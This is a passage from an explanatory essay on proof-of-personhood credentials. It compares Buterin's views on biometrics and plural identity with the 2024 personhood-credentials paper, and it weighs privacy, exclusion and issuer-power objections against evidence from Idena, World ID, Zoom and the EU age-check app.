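### From iris scans to plural identity

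Buterin had meanwhile been considering whether scanning bodies would work better. Buterin (2023), in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?*, looked mainly at Worldcoin, now called World, which scans people's irises with a device called the Orb. He grouped its risks under privacy, accessibility, centralisation and security. Anyone who scans a person's eyes could check whether she has enrolled. Many people live far from an Orb, and a dishonest manufacturer could invent as many people as it liked. Thieves could steal keys from phones, and people could sell their identities by enrolling with a buyer's key. He then compared three ways of proving personhood:

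| | Privacy | Accessibility and room to grow | Resistance to central control | Protection from invented people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vouching by other users | Low | Fairly low | Fairly high | High, if done well |
| Biometrics on ordinary phones | Fairly low | High | Fairly high | Low |
| Biometrics on special devices | Fairly high | Medium | Fairly low | Medium |

Vouching protects privacy least because it can expose who knows whom. It also excludes people who know no members, and it lets the wealthy and well connected collect several identities. Buterin expected phone-based checks to remain secure for only another year or two. He wanted to combine the methods by first enrolling tens of millions of people with biometrics, then relying increasingly on vouching among them.

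Two years later, Buterin was more worried about the rule of one identity per person. *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (Buterin, 2025) discusses World ID and passport-based systems and does not mention the 2024 paper. But it describes the same login as Ana's, which Buterin considers a great improvement on showing a passport.

His first objection is that people would lose pseudonyms they have now. An ordinary person can open about five Google accounts, using one under her own name and another for opinions her employer would dislike. If each site allows one account per person, she has to choose between those uses. Zero-knowledge proofs stop anyone from connecting her forum account to her bookshop account, but she still can't open a second account on the forum.

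A government or an employer could pressure someone to reveal her secret key, then use it to work out her pseudonym on every site. Buterin notes that the United States has started requiring visa applicants to make their social media accounts public. ID systems can also fail some people. Stateless people have no passport, and an injury can make someone's eyes unreadable. If sites accept only one form of ID, they can shut these people out entirely.

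Charging for accounts would avoid identity checks but favour the rich. Someone with ten times the money can buy ten times the votes, and because she also has ten times as much at stake, each vote is worth ten times as much to her. She therefore gains a hundred times as much. For this reason, Buterin thinks N identities should ideally cost N². If one costs $1, three cost $9 and a thousand cost $1 million. An activist could afford a spare pseudonym, but creating a large number of fake people would be very expensive.

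Buterin thinks the best practical approximation is plural identity, in which people establish identity through many overlapping communities or issuers, none of them dominant. People can vouch for each other, as in *Decentralized Society*, or sites can accept many kinds of ID, as most do today. Most people have a few forms of ID and can get another with some effort, but each additional one is harder to get. Plural identity stops working if nearly everyone uses one form of ID, because sites can then accept only that one. Buterin considers this the biggest danger of identity systems that try to include everyone.

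### How far the two sides differ

Both sides want some kind of identity check. In *Plurality*'s chapter "Identity and Personhood", Weyl, the Taiwanese technologist Audrey Tang and their co-authors warn that people with money have often gained control of online communities built on anonymity. Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, which is close to Buterin's second kind of plural identity. IPTF's *Resilient plural identity*, from a privacy task force at the Ethereum Foundation, describes people combining passports, email accounts and vouching from friends. IPTF's requirements rule out making any one source mandatory, but they also require each type of source to prevent people from enrolling twice, which is nearly the same as the credential limit.

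Buterin differs more from Adler and colleagues over whether there should be a known maximum number of identities per person. He objects even to a fixed limit of five, because someone who knows the limit can demand to see all five. Bounded credentials partly avoid this problem because few people would qualify with every issuer, so an employer could not be sure how many accounts to ask for. But if most sites ended up accepting only one government's credential, the employer would know how many. Adler and colleagues would not welcome that outcome, but their definition of a personhood credential does not prevent it.

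Neither side has a good way to stop people from renting out their credentials. Adler and colleagues rely on expiry and repeated checks to prevent transfers. Idena's history suggests that such measures work against sales, since puppeteering took hold where selling accounts had become unattractive. They did not stop renting, because Idena checked its users every one to three weeks and operators paid the puppets to come back each time. With five issuers and one account per credential, an operator would need at least 200 people to run 1,000 accounts, and the Russian operator had found more than 500.

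More frequent checks would raise a puppeteer's wage bill, but honest users would have to go through them too, unpaid. Buterin pointed out in 2023 that letting people re-register and cancel their old identity does not prevent them from renting out their identities. One of his suggestions was to have four randomly chosen local people supervise each enrolment, so that a briber could not control the key from the start. A participant could still hand over her key afterwards, as some of Idena's puppets seem to have done.

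Recovering an account through one's communities has a similar limit. It only helps people who want their accounts back, and a puppet who is content with her wage has no reason to ask.

There is better evidence for discounts. Once Idena had made pools visible, it gave each pool a single vote, however many accounts it contained. Ohlhaver and colleagues report that in May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts had about 61% of the accounts but only 2.4% of the votes. Users outside the pools had 89% of the votes and used them to change the reward system. However, the discount worked because operators had declared their pools to save running costs. They seem to have cared more about money than votes, and those pools still collected 70% of the rewards. Someone who hired puppets to sway an election or a public debate would have a strong reason to make the puppets' accounts look unrelated.

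## Objections about privacy, exclusion and power, and what deployment has shown

Buterin disagrees with Adler and colleagues about how websites should check that users are people, but both want some such checks. Many digital-rights groups and security researchers would rather stop them from spreading. Most of these critics write about online age checks, which many governments already require and which increasingly use the same zero-knowledge proofs as personhood credentials. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), an American digital-rights group, reported in April that more than half of US states had passed age-check laws. A month earlier, 438 researchers from 32 countries warned in an open letter that such laws are easy to get around, threaten privacy and probably do more harm than good, according to Techdirt's *438 Experts Said Age Verification Is Dangerous*.

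### How an optional credential becomes compulsory

Nouran Soliman, one of the 2024 paper's primary authors, points out in MIT's *How to prove humanity online* that credentials can be optional, with each website letting its users choose. Mind Matters (2024), a news site about AI, predicted that the credentials would start as voluntary and gradually become mandatory.

The best evidence for that prediction comes from a supporter of credentials, Renée DiResta of Georgetown University, who was a primary author of the 2024 paper. In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, DiResta recounts how the US government introduced the Social Security number in 1936 to track Social Security payments. The card carried a notice that nobody should use it for identification. In 1943 President Roosevelt ordered federal agencies to use the number whenever they set up a new system that needed one. The tax authority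 adopted it in 1962, and from 1970 banks had to collect it.

Personhood credentials could become compulsory even if nobody orders it. Sean McGregor, another of the paper's authors, argues in Freethink's *Can humans purge the bots without sacrificing our privacy?* that without credentials, people will assume that anyone they meet online is a bot until proven otherwise. If he is right, once most people have a credential, they will probably assume that anyone without one is a bot. Adler and colleagues expect similar suspicion of AI agents that nobody vouches for, and the same reasoning applies to people.

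Good privacy protection may even speed this up. A forum that demanded passports would lose many users, but it has less reason not to demand a credential that reveals almost nothing. White similarly expected more clubs to ask for proof of a clean criminal record once such proof became cheap.

Adler and colleagues suggest that websites use credentials to unlock extra features and keep the basic service open to everyone. They also ask whether websites that are not allowed to demand government ID today should be allowed to demand a government-issued personhood credential. As a precedent, they cite an Indian Supreme Court ruling that banks may not require customers to provide details from Aadhaar, the national ID system, to open an account.

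Only law can stop a website from turning away people who have no credential, because cryptography only controls what the website learns from a credential. Similarly, EFF argued in July 2025 that using zero-knowledge proofs for age checks does not stop a company from asking for information it doesn't need, or from asking repeatedly.

The privacy objection is strongest for websites that currently require no proof of identity. Sites that already require a passport scan would clearly improve privacy by accepting a credential instead, as Adler and colleagues recommend.

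### People without papers

About 850 million people have no official identity document, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity they can use for online transactions, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite. The authors accept that credentials based on government ID would reach some countries and groups late, and that refugees might struggle to get or keep one. They also argue that a personhood credential might be easier to get than a full digital identity and could give people access to services that now exclude them.

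That would help the 850 million only if some issuers verify people by something other than identity documents. The alternatives exclude people too. DiResta notes that manual labour can wear down fingerprints, and that failed Aadhaar checks have reportedly kept eligible people from food rations. Buterin warned that vouching leaves out people who know no members. Because the methods exclude different people, having several issuers would reduce exclusion, but only on websites that accept more than one.

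People can also lose access after they have enrolled. EFF points out that even people who have ID may lack a current one, because their licence has expired, their address has changed or they are waiting for a replacement. Adler and colleagues want credentials to survive a change of citizenship or residence, and issuers to test their fallback procedures on unusual cases. They also propose subsidies for enrolment and help for groups that are slow to adopt the technology. Issuers can improve recovery procedures themselves, but guaranteeing access to vital services without a credential would require a law.

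### Speech without a credential

Adler and colleagues concede that readers may discount what unverified people write, or even label it disinformation. A hostile government could exploit this by keeping credentials from its opponents. Readers abroad might then take the opponents' posts for the work of bots, so the government would not have to delete them. Adler and colleagues add that some people will keep quiet if they fear that a credential could reveal their identity, even if it can't.

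Some legal scholars argue that the US constitutional protection of free speech should not cover AI output. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists lost anonymity, more surveillance and "pressure to use identity or personhood as a proxy for authorship" among the possible drawbacks of that position. A personhood credential would be a poor proxy, since holders can still post AI-written text and people who write their own may not have one.

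The 2024 paper offers less on this problem than on access. Better privacy may reassure people who are nervous about speaking, and a law could stop public bodies from ignoring unverified comments. But neither would make ordinary readers trust an account without a badge.

### The power of issuers and platforms

EFF's *ZKP’s Aren’t Age Verification Silver Bullets* (2026) warns that an issuer could track every use of a credential, and that an authoritarian government could press the issuer to cut someone off. Whether the issuer can track use depends on the design. If a phone has to fetch a new token from the issuer for each login, the issuer learns when the phone's owner goes online and perhaps where. In a system like Ana's, the phone makes the proof itself, so the issuer learns nothing from the login. The Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA), an industry group, replied that bad implementations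 are at fault, and that audits against international standards can catch them.

EFF's second danger is harder to prevent by design. Ana's issuer cannot cancel her key because it cannot tell which one is hers. But if credentials expire quickly, she has to return regularly with her passport, and the issuer can refuse her each time. Quick expiry, which protects against thieves, would also give a hostile government repeated chances to exclude its critics.

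DiResta expects private issuers to push for ever more uses of their credentials, and warns of a "personhood oligopoly" in which a few companies control access to economic or civic life. Adler and colleagues add that issuers may choose which websites to serve and large platforms may choose issuers that suit their own interests. Platforms would also gain power over their users, because someone banned by mistake or under an unfair rule could no longer come back with a new email address.

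Some of their remedies are technical, such as storing as little data as possible and publishing the software. Others, including democratic oversight and a "right to be forgotten", require legislation. That right conflicts with the limit on credentials per person, because if an issuer erases every trace of Ana's enrolment, she can enrol again. Even if she hands in her old key first, she will escape every ban on it by using the new one.

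Most users cannot check any of these protections for themselves. Adler and colleagues leave open the question of how someone without cryptographic expertise could confirm that an issuer keeps its promises. Audits help, but users then have to trust the auditor instead. Adler and colleagues also describe a simple trick that audits do little to prevent, in which a dishonest website tells users to upload their ID to "re-authenticate" a credential. Standard renewal procedures would make such a request look suspicious, and laws against collecting the data would give victims some recourse.

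Celi, Den Hartog and Haddadi, researchers at the browser company Brave, argue in *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification* that many proposed systems are still fragile, and that relying on central authorities creates new points of control. McGregor was too confident in telling Freethink in 2024 that "the technological issues are solved", given the weaknesses that AI companies have since found in widely used cryptography.

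### Does OpenAI's link to World discredit the paper?

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, whose models can help people make convincing fakes. He also co-founded Tools for Humanity, which sells World ID, a way to recognise real people. Three of the 2024 paper's 32 authors worked at OpenAI, including two of the three corresponding authors, and the acknowledgments name a Tools for Humanity employee as a contributor to the paper's ideas. A reader could reasonably suspect that OpenAI was helping to create a market for Altman's other company.

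Adler and colleagues disclosed Altman's two roles only in a footnote to the acknowledgments, where they added that the paper does not endorse World ID. In the acknowledgments themselves, they mention their disagreement over biometrics.

The paper mostly supports this account. Its definition of a credential requires neither biometrics nor worldwide uniqueness, and it warns that cryptocurrency tokens can create complicated financial ties between issuers and users. This is a particular problem for World, which gives people its own token, WLD, for enrolling.

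Still, World benefits if governments and websites accept the general case for credentials, whichever design the authors prefer. This conflict of interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence. There is fairly good evidence on how bad the problem is, including Turing test results that do not depend on OpenAI's claims, but much less on how well credentials work.

### What potential users think

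Ide and Sharma (2025), of Pennsylvania State University, interviewed 23 people online for a study also called *Personhood Credentials*. They first reviewed 15 existing systems, from World ID and Idena to national ID schemes, and tried signing up where they could. In the interviews, participants then described how they would want to get and manage a credential, and sketched designs.

Participants were wary of the "unknown risk" of a new technology. Their willingness to use it depended on what data they would have to provide, who issued the credential and what kind of service asked for it. They saw some benefits in online games and paid surveys, where fake participants take places from real ones. Many of their suggestions would give issuers more to do, including regular biometric checks, credentials that expire, and government supervision. These measures are meant to keep thieves out, but they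 are hard to reconcile with the fears of civil-liberties groups.

Interviews with 23 people can show what kinds of worries exist, but not how common they are. The participants were also judging an idea rather than a credential they had used for months.

In a November 2025 survey by DiResta and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown, more than three quarters of respondents were willing to use credentials for finance or health care, but only about a quarter would use them on social media. This is awkward for the 2024 paper because banks and hospitals usually need to know a customer's name anyway, whereas social media is where anonymous proof of personhood should be most useful.

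### World ID in practice

World's Orb photographs a person's face and irises and turns the iris pattern into a code. According to the trade publication Biometric Update, the system splits each code into pieces stored across several computers, which can jointly determine only whether they have seen that code before. This check is meant to enforce the credential limit, and zero-knowledge proofs are meant to provide unlinkable pseudonymity, the 2024 paper's two requirements. As designed, World ID comes close to meeting both, though its users have to trust the Orb.

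World redesigned World ID in April 2026, addressing some of the problems with lost and stolen keys. Salmon (2026), in *World launches upgraded ID for apps, AI & business*, reports that World ID is now built around an account whose owner can replace its keys or recover access. If a site bans the account, the ban could stay in force after the user changes keys. World also introduced nullifiers that work only once. These make a user's visits harder to link, but a site will need another way to recognise a banned user.

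World announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. By January 2025 it claimed 10 million "verified humans", according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million ‘verified humans’ amid continued legal blocks*. The Wikipedia article *World (blockchain)* gives a figure of 25 million people for February 2025, which probably includes app users who never had a scan.

Issuers have an incentive to inflate such figures. DiResta reports that the founder of a rival, Humanity Protocol, admitted in leaked audio from 2025 that the network had verified only about one million of its roughly nine million "Human IDs" as human.

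In 2026 World turned to businesses. In April, Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported that World had struggled to persuade everyday internet users to sign up and was announcing integrations with Zoom, Tinder, DocuSign and others. World said the identity company Okta was planning a product to verify that a human is behind an AI agent. Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026) reports that in October World launched tools for banks that combine its credentials with checks that a live person is present.

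The Zoom integration goes further than a personhood credential, which cannot show who is at the keyboard. When someone joins a meeting, the World app compares the face on the video with the one the Orb recorded. If they match, a "Verified Human" badge appears. According to Biometric Update, Zoom says the comparison happens on the user's device and that Zoom receives no biometric data.

The check targets frauds like the one at the engineering company Arup, where an employee wired about $25.5 million after a video call with deepfakes of his chief financial officer and several colleagues. A fraudster using a deepfake of the officer should fail the check, because the face on screen would not match the fraudster's own scan. But the badge does not confirm a name, so it would help less if the employee had never seen the real officer.

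Companies began to get general access to the Zoom check on October 18. Torpey's (2026) *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call* reports that World offers to put Orbs in clients' offices. An employee whose boss asks for a scan may not feel free to refuse, even if World ID remains optional. Torpey also found that some early partners had a financial interest in World's success. Bain Capital's crypto arm had bought WLD tokens twice, and the investment firm Pantera Capital had led a $52.5 million purchase in July. These partners' adoption is weak evidence of independent demand.

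Regulators have mostly objected to how World collects data. Jake Wiener of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, accused World of "bribing the poorest and most vulnerable people" to hand over biometrics that they can never change. By 2024, Kenya and Spain were among the countries that had ordered it to stop, although Adler and colleagues note that some governments later lifted their restrictions. In October 2025, Colombia ordered World to close its operation there and delete its iris data for violating data protection law. Biometric Update, citing activists, reported that World disputed the proceedings.

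These orders show that an issuer can break the law at enrolment, when it has the most power over the people signing up, even if it has designed a private login. They are not evidence that World's cryptography fails.

### Government alternatives

A government could issue credentials without World's token or scanners, and most governments already have registers that reveal duplicates. Adler and colleagues describe British Columbia's Person Credential as similar to what they propose, but do not claim that it meets both of their requirements. A province can easily limit each resident to one credential, but unlinkable pseudonymity is harder, because each website would have to recognise a returning user without receiving anything that the province or another website could match to its own records.

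The European Union's digital wallet shows how easily a government system can fall short of the requirements for a personhood credential. By the end of 2026, all 27 member states should be able to offer age checks through a small app that will become part of the wallet. EFF reports that the app is already rolling out, though its promised zero-knowledge proofs are not yet in place. Even with those proofs, an age check would not meet the credential limit in practice unless the app also gave each site a nullifier, because one adult could prove her age on a thousand accounts. Adler and colleagues also note that a digital ID's period of validity may undermine privacy by helping websites work out which visits came from the same person.

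In July 2026, a contributor to a cryptography mailing list wrote that people could already bypass the EU app with a browser add-on, even in large numbers. Gutmann (2026) replied in *Anonymous age verification* that such a system does not have to stop everyone, and that solving half the problem would make a huge difference. This is a reasonable defence of age checks, since a child who gets around one gains access only for themselves. It is a weaker defence of personhood credentials, because one person who gets around the limit can create thousands of accounts.

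### Do the checks reduce deception?

No published study appears to have compared fake accounts or fraud on a service before and after it adopted personhood credentials. The companies mostly report enrolments, partners and features. Outsiders have documented legal violations and weak consumer demand. The best evidence about renting verified accounts still comes from Idena, and DiResta expects a similar trade in "mule" accounts to develop around credentials.

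The banking and Zoom tools may produce better evidence, since companies can count fraudulent transfers more easily than a social network can count fake users. But banks know their customers' names, so a fall in bank fraud would be weak evidence that anonymous credentials can keep sockpuppets out of a public debate.
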